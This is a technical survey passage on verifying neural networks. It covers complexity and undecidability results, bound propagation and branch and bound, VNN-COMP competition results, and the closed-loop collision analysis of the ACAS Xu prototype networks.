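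Convexity makes some questions easier. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a convex, bowl-shaped function of the inputs. Froese and colleagues show that the L₁-Lipschitz constant of these networks can be computed in polynomial time. This constant measures how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute differences. If the size is instead the largest single difference, the computation takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, and the exponent doesn't grow with that number.

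The difficulty of the question about forbidden actions depends on the direction of the threshold. Checking whether a convex output can fall below τ is a linear program. Checking whether it can rise above τ requires looking only at the corners of the box, because a convex function always reaches its maximum at a corner. But the number of corners doubles with each input, so five inputs give 32 corners and 100 inputs give 2¹⁰⁰. Another of Soltanalian's examples implies that no efficient method works in general unless P = NP. For any graph, the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges is a convex function that a network can compute with two ReLU units per edge. Its maximum equals the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices, which is NP-hard to find.

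### Transformer encoders

Transformers process sequences such as text through several layers, whose attention heads combine information from different positions. An encoder then computes its output from the last position. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether some input sequence makes a given encoder output 1. A sequence can be arbitrarily long, so no box of fixed dimension contains all the inputs.

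They prove the problem undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists often study, which use exact arithmetic and attend only to the positions with the highest score. The proof uses a tiling problem that no algorithm can decide. Roughly, the input sequence lists coloured tiles row by row, and attention heads locate each tile's neighbours so the encoder can check whether the colours match. The encoder problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

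Limiting the length makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if the limit is written in binary. Fixed-width numbers also make the problem decidable, even with no limit on length, because an encoder with finitely many values can distinguish only finitely many kinds of position. The problem is then in NEXP if the position codes repeat regularly. It is NEXP-hard if the codes can be arbitrary, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.

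These theorems apply to methods that always give a correct answer. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing verification methods for transformers aren't complete, so the results don't directly limit them. A transformer that reads images of one fixed size is also easier to verify, because its input length never changes.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which run the network on a whole set of inputs at once and may fail to reach a verdict. The best current tools combine both ideas. A network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, shows how:

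`g = relu(x + y − 1) + relu(x − y)`

Suppose the network chooses the forbidden action if g exceeds 1.2. The true maximum of g is 1, so the network is safe, but the verifier has not yet proved this.

The simplest method computes a range for each unit. Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1 and g is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove safety, because the method ignores that the two units depend on the same inputs.

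Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. For a weighted sum z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2. The first unit is therefore at most (x + y)/2 and the second at most (x − y + 1)/2. Adding these cancels y and leaves x + 1/2, so g is at most 1.5. In a deep network, the tool propagates these linear bounds through all the layers, which takes about as much work as running the network several times.

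The bound of 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the verifier branches by splitting the problem according to whether a unit is on or off:

- If the first unit is off, g is at most (x − y + 1)/2, which is at most 1. This case is safe.
- If the first unit is on, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits the second unit too.
- If both units are on, g = 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
- If only the first is on, g = x + y − 1, which is also at most 1.

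Three cases are enough to check all four activation patterns because one bound settled two of them. This method is called branch and bound. In a larger network, a single bound near the top of the tree can settle billions of patterns. The method is complete for ReLU networks because fixing every unit makes the network linear, but k undecided units may require up to 2ᵏ cases.

Units whose weighted sum keeps the same sign throughout the box need no splitting. A small box usually leaves few units undecided, which is a major reason the worst case is rare. One benchmark tests this with networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes them harder to verify.

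### Results from the VNN-COMP competitions

Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, typically from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95%. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had grown from 16 to 24 benchmarks, so the small drop doesn't mean that the tool got worse.

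α,β-CROWN runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and also adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten its bounds. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks with similar techniques. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

The shares solved by α,β-CROWN vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
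|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Logical formulas as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| Image classification, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
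| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | not given | images | not included | 63.3% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the tool solved all 18 of its tasks, some of which change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify. Besides ReLUs, they contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, so fixing which ReLUs are on doesn't make the network linear.

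The 100 networks that encode logical formulas come from a construction much like Soltanalian's. Four tools solved all of them in 2026. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and 500 clauses, which is small for today's solvers, and the hardness only shows as formulas grow.

Some of the percentages are low because the benchmark designers deliberately selected harder tasks. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed the images that bound propagation could verify without branching. For the last benchmark in the table, they ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. Only 5% of the tasks timed out, though 14% did for one network. They then chose 60 tasks, 30% of which had timed out.

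SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows roughly how much branching matters. It searches for a violation, then tries bound propagation once, and gives up if both fail. It solved 1,551 tasks (46%), including half of the collision avoidance tasks. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't exact, but a single pass clearly isn't enough for many tasks.

### How far to trust a verdict of "safe"

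The organisers can confirm a reported violation by running the network on it. They can't check a verdict of "safe" this way, so it counts as correct unless some tool produces a violation. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 tasks as safe, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result is weak evidence that all 200 are safe, because the designers had already removed the tasks for which they could find a violation, and a faulty tool would probably not have been penalised on the rest. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

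α,β-CROWN received one penalty in 2026, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden violations that are hard to find. Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal that tools should output proofs of safety for an independent program to check. They also point out that many tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds, so a verdict can be wrong very close to the threshold.

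### From classifiers to policies

Many of the competition's tasks concern classifiers and small changes to a particular input, such as changing each pixel of an image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A policy usually needs a guarantee over a much larger region, and the control benchmarks are closer to this. One involves checking whether certain properties hold over the entire allowed range of states in control problems with two to six state variables. It combines the policy and a model of the environment in one network. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 tasks in this benchmark and all 80 in a similar one about a small simulated drone. These tasks are feasible largely because the networks have few inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

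A policy that steers by camera has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write down a box that contains exactly the images of a clear taxiway, for example. One benchmark avoids this problem by placing an image generator in front of the controller of a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 of its tasks. However, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

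## A network that runs without a time limit: an undecidable case

Verifying one decision of a ReLU network can take exponential time, but an algorithm can always do it by trying every pattern of on and off units. If the network runs in a loop with exact numbers and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can give the correct answer for every network. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this even for an environment that only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

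The problem is to decide whether a loop that starts in a given set of states can ever reach a set of target states. If the targets are the unsafe states, the answer "no" means the system is safe. Researchers already knew that complicated environments make this problem undecidable even without a controller. The new theorem shows that the network alone is enough to make it undecidable.

### A machine with two counters

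The proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers. Such a machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁. Each counter holds a whole number of any size and starts at zero. There are four instructions:

- `INC(i)` adds one to counter i.
- `DEC(i)` subtracts one from counter i, unless it is already zero.
- `JZ(i, m)` jumps to line m if counter i is zero, and otherwise goes on to the next line.
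- `STOP` ends the run.

Three numbers describe the machine completely at any moment: the current line p and the values of the two counters. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can do any computation an ordinary computer can, if the data are suitably encoded. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, none can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts.

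Here is a machine with three lines:

- line 0: `INC(0)`
- line 1: `JZ(1, 0)`
- line 2: `STOP`

It adds one to c₀, then jumps back to line 0 because c₁ is zero, so it never stops. Its run, written as (p, c₀, c₁), is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on.

### The machine as a network

A network can simulate this machine if it takes p, c₀ and c₁ as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. It first has to test which line the machine is on. For line k, three ReLU units are enough:

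`aₖ = relu(p − k + 1) − 2·relu(p − k) + relu(p − k − 1)`

If p = k, this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. If p is a smaller whole number, all three units output zero. If p is larger, the terms cancel. For example, p = k + 3 gives 4 − 6 + 2 = 0.

The increment on line 0 now amounts to adding a₀ to both p and c₀. The jump on line 1 needs one more unit, `relu(a₁ − c₁)`, which outputs one if the machine is on line 1 and c₁ is zero, and zero otherwise. The whole network is

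- `p′ = p + a₀ + a₁ − 2·relu(a₁ − c₁)`
- `c₀′ = c₀ + a₀`
- `c₁′ = c₁`

Suppose the machine is on line 0 with c₀ = 4 and c₁ = 0. Then a₀ = relu(1) − 2·relu(0) + relu(−1) = 1, and a₁ = relu(0) − 2·relu(−1) + relu(−2) = 0. The network outputs (1, 5, 0), so the machine has moved to line 1 and c₀ has gone up by one.

The environment returns (1, 5, 0) as the next input. Then a₀ = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, a₁ = 1, and the extra unit outputs relu(1 − 0) = 1. The new line is 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the output is (0, 5, 0), which is correct.

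Other machines work the same way. A decrement of c₀ on line k replaces c₀ with `relu(c₀ − aₖ)`, which cannot fall below zero. The `STOP` line has no indicator, so a network that reaches that line repeats its input forever.

Schilling and Zimmermann arrange the computation slightly differently. They build one block of units for each instruction and run all the blocks in parallel. The block for the current line computes the new state, while the others copy the old one. The output layer adds up the results and subtracts the surplus copies.

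The network starts at (0, 0, 0), and its target is any state in which p is the number of the `STOP` line. It reaches the target exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for every such loop would also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

### How small the network can be

In Schilling and Zimmermann's construction, the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. It starts from a single state, and the target only requires one output to equal a given number. Only the width of the layers grows with the length of the program. The shorter formulas above fit into two hidden layers.

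Another version uses a network with a single, wide hidden layer. It spreads one pass through the original network over seven steps of the loop, and each step computes one layer and passes on the result. A marker moves through seven positions to track the current step, and a state counts as a target only when the marker is back at the start. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

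The idea goes back to *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), in which Siegelmann and Sontag built a network of fewer than 100,000 units that can simulate any Turing machine. Its units are ReLUs with their output capped at 1. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992), they reduced the number of units to about 1,000.

In *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hyötyniemi (1996) built networks from ordinary ReLUs, with one unit for each variable and one for each program line, plus two extra for each conditional jump. A value of one passes from line to line to mark the current instruction. A three-line program that copies a number takes seven units.

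Later results cover loops closer to those in control problems. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking the CTL formula `AF accept` is undecidable for ReLU policies. The proof stores the two halves of a Turing machine's tape in two real numbers, and the environment can again be trivial.

The network can also be very narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, simulate any Turing machine with a network that has at most four units in each layer. Reaching a target is then

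- NP-complete if a time limit of T steps counts as an input of length T;
- NEXP-complete if the limit is written in ordinary digits;
- undecidable if there is no limit.

A box of starting states complicates such proofs because most points in the box don't encode a tape, and a simulation might turn one of these points into a false "crash". Bournez and colleagues use one of their four coordinates as an alarm. It rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never falls again. A state counts as a target only if the alarm is zero.

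This undecidability does not depend on learning. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* that reachability is undecidable even for physical systems that follow explicitly programmed rules.

### Finding crashes but not confirming safety

If a loop has a single starting state, a computer can simulate it step by step and will eventually find any crash. A region of starting states produces infinitely many runs, so the checker has to handle them all at once.

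Schilling and Zimmermann do this with automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. An automaton for x + y = z, for example, reads the digits of all three numbers side by side and tracks the carry. Sälzer, Alsmann, Bruse and Lange had shown that every ReLU network has an automaton that accepts exactly that network's input-output pairs.

If the environment has such an automaton too, the checker can join the two into an automaton for one step of the loop, then build automata for two steps, three steps and so on. For each number of steps, it can check whether any starting state leads to an unsafe state. This works for environments that switch between several linear rules, which is enough to model adaptive cruise control.

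If an unsafe run exists, the search ends when it reaches that run's length. If the loop is safe, the search never ends, and the user can't tell at any point whether a crash is still to come. Problems with this kind of one-sided procedure are called semi-decidable. No method can confirm safety in every safe case. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for crashes, and one of the two would always finish, which would decide an undecidable problem.

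### What this means for one policy

Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions. For one network, one starting state and one target, the answer is either yes or no. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is therefore correct, though it may be hard to know which.

This is easy for the three-line machine. c₁ starts at zero and no step changes it, so line 1 always jumps back and the network never reaches line 2. The network is therefore safe for all time, even though no algorithm can check every network in its class.

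Other members of the class are much harder to check. A counter machine can search for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and n greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. The corresponding network is safe, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

In any given formal system that proves only true statements, some safe networks have no safety proof. A computer can list all the proofs in the system. If every safe network had a safety proof, the computer could decide whether any network is safe by listing proofs while searching for a crash, but no algorithm can decide this for every network. A stronger system may cover more networks, but the same argument applies to it. There is no particular reason to think that a policy trained to balance a pole is one of the networks without a proof.

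The problem remains undecidable even for a single fixed network if the starting state can vary. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. Bournez and colleagues turn such a machine into one fixed network that takes the program as part of its starting state. No algorithm can tell for every starting state whether this network reaches its target.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends undecidability from whether a program stops to almost every property of the function it computes. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

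To see why, suppose the property is "outputs 7 for some input". Given any machine, we can write a program that runs the machine and outputs 7 if it stops. This program has the property exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that checks for the property would also decide whether any machine stops. If the property is instead one that holds for a program that never outputs anything, the same argument works for the opposite property.

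Hyötyniemi similarly concluded that no algorithm can determine, for every network in a loop, whether the system is stable. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that it is undecidable whether a recurrent ReLU network that classifies strings accepts any string at all. Bollig expects most other non-trivial verification tasks for these networks to be undecidable too.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as the number of layers in a network, or to what the program does in its first thousand steps. It also doesn't rule out an algorithm that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that checking rules that have no time limit is undecidable in general, then uses algorithms of this kind to verify such rules for particular trained policies.

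### The assumption of exact numbers

The simulation needs counters that can grow without limit, which no real computer has. The common 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216, and adding one to that gives 16,777,216 again. The network for the three-line machine would therefore stop counting after about 34 million steps and alternate between two states forever. With any fixed number of bits, the loop has finitely many states, so the question is decidable, though PSPACE-complete.

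The problem can be undecidable even when the network's values stay small. Siegelmann and Sontag store a counter as a binary fraction with as many ones as the count, so three becomes 0.111, or 0.875 in decimal. To add one, the network halves the fraction and adds a half, which gives 0.1111, or 0.9375. To subtract one, it doubles the fraction and subtracts one. Every value stays between zero and one, but the number of digits grows with the count. If each unit could output only zero or one, the network would have finitely many states.

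Small errors quickly ruin simulations that store a tape as a fraction. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4, so moving it by one cell can multiply a coordinate, and any error in it, by four. After k such moves, an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε. The 64-bit floating-point format has 53 significant bits, or about 26 base-4 digits, so a rounding error can reach the first digit after roughly 26 moves.

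Bournez and colleagues suspect the problem is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, because such networks can't move later digits to the front. They leave open both this question and the complexity of checking trained networks.

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies networks that read a sequence while updating a memory of fixed dimension. It proves that the question of whether such a network accepts at least one input can be undecidable even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, as with transformer encoders. The result depends on the precision having no upper limit.

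Another way to drop exactness is to require that a small amount of noise makes no difference. Blanc (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, informally calls undecidability an artifact of a theory that always assumes exact values. A system is robust in this sense if every state it can reach under arbitrarily small noise at each step can also be reached without noise.

Reachability is decidable for robust systems because one of two searches must succeed. The first looks for an unsafe run without noise. The second tries smaller and smaller noise levels, looking for one at which the system stays safe. In a bounded region, the second search can test each level by dividing the region into finitely many small cells.

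Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for suitable systems if noise of size 2⁻ᵐ makes no difference, where m is polynomial in the size of the input. This is the same class as for fixed-width numbers, and in both cases a checker needs only polynomially many bits to store a state accurately enough.

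The network for the three-line machine is safe but not robust. Noise of up to 0.001 per step could push c₁ from 0 to 1 in about a thousand steps, and by then the network would have reached line 2. Smaller noise would have the same effect but take longer. Neither search would finish on this network, although we can prove it safe just by showing that c₁ never changes without noise.

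## Aircraft collision avoidance with rounded states

Rounding breaks the simulations used in the undecidability proofs, but it can make a neural policy easier to check. If a policy sees only rounded measurements within a limited range, it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a computer can run the network on each one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied this idea to a closed loop of two aircraft, one of which follows turn advice from a set of neural networks. They tried to prove that the aircraft never collide, but found cases in which they do.

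### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, the intruder:

- clear of conflict, which means that no turn is needed;
- weak left or weak right, a turn of 1.5 degrees per second;
- strong left or strong right, a turn of 3 degrees per second.

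The choice depends on seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction as seen from the ownship, its heading relative to the ownship's, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

The designers computed a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of these variables, so the aircraft only has to look up the best one. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version thinned to 120 million grid points needed over two gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

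They therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A single large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one network runs at a time, and it takes the other five variables as inputs. In the version that verification researchers use, each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units.

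In ten million simulated encounters, the networks did about as well as the table, with a near mid-air collision probability of 1.45 in 10,000 compared with 1.47 in 10,000 for the table. However, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it requires a turn. Julian and colleagues had measured 90% to 94% for turns with their large network, so some of the gap may come from differences between versions of the networks and tables.

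These networks are research prototypes based on an early version of the table. The certified system uses lookup tables, so a collision caused by the networks doesn't show that the certified system is unsafe.

### What one-step checks leave out

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced rules for single decisions by these networks. One rule requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. The rules became a standard benchmark of 186 tasks. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. Ladner and colleagues now allow only 116 seconds per task.

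A network can obey the rule about an intruder straight ahead by alternating left and right turn commands every second, but the aircraft then keeps flying almost straight towards the intruder. Obeying the rule also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft turns early enough. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

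Boniol and colleagues found that even the original lookup tables break some of the rules. Four of the ten rules fail on at least one table, though most were originally meant for a single network each.

### Assumptions about the encounter

To check whole encounters, Bak and Tran needed a model of how the aircraft move. They chose assumptions that make the system's task easier:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
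- The ownship also keeps its speed constant, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
- It follows every advisory immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- The sensors are perfect.

A real system has to cope with harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

In an initial state, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range. In an unsafe state, they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and the time until they lose vertical separation is zero. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, in any direction. Either the aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout, or the time until they lose vertical separation falls by one second per step.

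### Working backwards from a collision

As *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains, a forward method computes which states the system can reach and checks that none is dangerous. A backward method starts from the dangerous states and checks that no initial state leads to them. The backward method suits this problem because the aircraft can collide only within a circle of 500 feet, while an encounter can begin anywhere outside a circle of 60,760 feet. Only relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran could assume that every collision happens with the intruder at the origin, flying due east.

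The first step was to round the network's inputs, using steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed, and 1.5 degrees for heading. The aircraft's actual motion is not rounded. If the intruder is 1,730 feet east of the ownship, for example, the network receives 1,750, the middle of the interval from 1,500 to 2,000.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick a small region of collision states and a last advisory, such as "strong right".
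2. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship was turning strongly to the right.
3. List all the rounded states that overlap this earlier region, and run the network on each. The advisory before "strong right" determines which network was in use, so do this for all five possibilities.
4. Keep the parts of the region where the network outputs "strong right", and discard the rest, because the policy would have done something else there.
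5. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in any part that remains, report a collision. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with each remaining part.

If no predecessors remain for a region of collision states, no encounter can end in that region. The rounded system is safe if this holds for every such region.

Step 2 can be exact because the turn rate doesn't change within a second. Multiplying a state by a fixed matrix then gives its only predecessor for a given advisory. The matrix turns any region with flat sides into another such region, so errors don't build up over the sixty or more steps of an encounter. A forward method that encloses all possible outcomes in boxes usually has to make the boxes a little too large at every step.

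The heading rounding also matches the turn rates. A second of weak turning changes the heading by exactly one 1.5-degree step, and a second of strong turning changes it by two. A region that starts within one heading interval therefore always stays within a single interval, and only its position can spread over several rounded values.

### Collisions within a minute

With these rounding steps, the collision circle needs 4 squares. There are also 11 intervals for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 for the heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion. Multiplying these six counts gives 1,267,200 regions to check.

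The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran then ran the original system, without rounding, from the same initial states, and the aircraft collided there too.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keep commanding right turns for almost a minute, but the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an extra advisory not to turn might help.

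In another encounter, the networks cause the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, but the slow ownship is already moving out of its way. The starting values imply that the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The networks command right turns that bring the ownship back into the intruder's path, and after 61 seconds the aircraft are only 254 feet apart. As Bak and Tran note, a system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that wouldn't have happened without it.

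In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

They also tested how well random simulation finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations. Even in 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second.

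### A speed range with a proof

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to higher speeds:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Position and speed steps | Regions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 500 feet, 100 feet per second | 1,267,200 | collisions in the original system, usually within a minute |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 250 feet, 50 feet per second | 3.7 million | rounded system proved safe in 32 minutes |
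| 950 to 1,000 | made finer until a collision appeared | not given | collision in the original system at 964 feet per second |

The proof covers every permitted intruder speed and direction, but it has limited practical value. Speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour) are around the speed of sound and faster than most unmanned aircraft fly.

The search also tests for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they get 2,400 feet closer between tests, so they could cross the whole danger zone undetected. If the same encounter began a little farther away, a test would usually fall inside the zone, so the search probably misses few collisions. Still, the proof doesn't strictly cover the time between tests. Bak and Tran say known techniques for continuous time could extend it to do so.

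### What the method guarantees

The method is sound for the rounded system, meaning that if the backward search reports nothing, no encounter in that system ends in a collision. If one did, its last state would lie in one of the regions where the search starts. The search would keep each earlier state as it stepped back, because the network gave the advisory in question there. It would eventually reach the initial state and report it.

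If the search finds a collision in the rounded system that doesn't occur in the original, Bak and Tran halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They also prove that this process is complete in the sense that it ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original.

The argument's main case is a collision that doesn't depend on the exact starting state: every start within some small ball leads to a collision through the same advisories. The final states of these encounters fill a region with positive volume. After enough halvings, one of the regions where the backward search begins fits entirely inside it, and tracing that region back leads to a start in the ball. For collisions that require one exact starting state, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer numbers and might need impractically fine rounding.

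The theorem also assumes that each search ends. In theory, a search could follow predecessors forever without reaching an initial state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

The check runs the network only at the middle of each cell of rounded values, so neither outcome proves that the original system is safe. The original network might give a bad advisory elsewhere in the cell. The proof would apply only to an aircraft that used the rounded policy, with a rounding step in front of the networks. This policy is something like the lookup table that the networks replaced, except that the aircraft computes each entry when it needs it instead of storing the table.

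### Why the number of variables matters more than the network

The search only runs the network and never analyses its weights or which units are on, so it would work equally well for a network with a million units, a network with operations other than ReLUs, or a policy that isn't a neural network. If each run of the network takes twice as long, the search spends twice as long running it.

This is consistent with the proof that checking a single decision is NP-hard. That proof concerns all inputs in a continuous box, while rounding replaces the policy with a different one that has finitely many inputs.

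That number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose we round each variable to ten values and can run the network a million times per second:

| Variables | Rounded states | Time to run the network on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

Finer rounding has a similar effect. Halving every rounding step multiplies the number of states by 32 with five variables and by about a million with twenty. Searching backwards helps because it visits only the states that could lead to a collision, but with many variables even the collision states can be too numerous.

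The method also depends on the simple flight model. If the intruder may turn, a state no longer has just one predecessor for each advisory. With sensor noise, the network may receive any of several rounded states, and the search has to cover them all. With nonlinear equations of motion, the predecessors of a region with flat sides may form a curved region, which the search could only approximate.

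### Proofs without rounding

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system inspired by ACAS Xu, without rounding the networks' inputs. They divided the states into 74.1 million cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then computed the reachable cells forwards in time until the set stopped changing. This took 227 processor-hours, even though the speeds were fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

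For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, with 38,400 starting regions. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most about 2.2 processor-hours. This is much less computation than the HorizontalCAS proof needed, but that proof applies to the networks without rounding.

Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't extend that proof to the case where both aircraft fly at the same speed. Allowing position errors of up to 5% of the distance made the analysis of the networks about a hundred times slower, and they couldn't prove safety in that case either.

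Other researchers have analysed the original ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop, but only for small sets of starting states. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten encounters at equal altitude, each with fixed speeds and a starting area of 10,000 by 400 feet for the ownship. Two tools proved all ten safe. One needed 172 seconds per encounter on average and the other about 39 hours. An earlier method, from *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), could verify only 75% of the area in the seven encounters where the intruder comes from the side. These proofs don't contradict the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the ten starting areas cover only a tiny part of the possible encounters.

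In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) propose a series of intermediate problems. The easiest vary one aspect of the encounter, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest varies them all. They also suggest variants with delays, imprecise turns, an intruder that manoeuvres, or a detailed F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft. They consider the hardest version out of reach for current verification tools, and warn that rounding may not work for systems with more inputs. The collisions Bak and Tran found already show that the full system is unsafe with a straight-flying intruder, so the remaining task is to find which starting states are safe.

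Research on closed loops has also continued with simpler aircraft systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on twelve benchmarks, including VerticalCAS, which issues advisories to climb or descend. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a different method to prove that some networks for vertical advisories are safe for all time.

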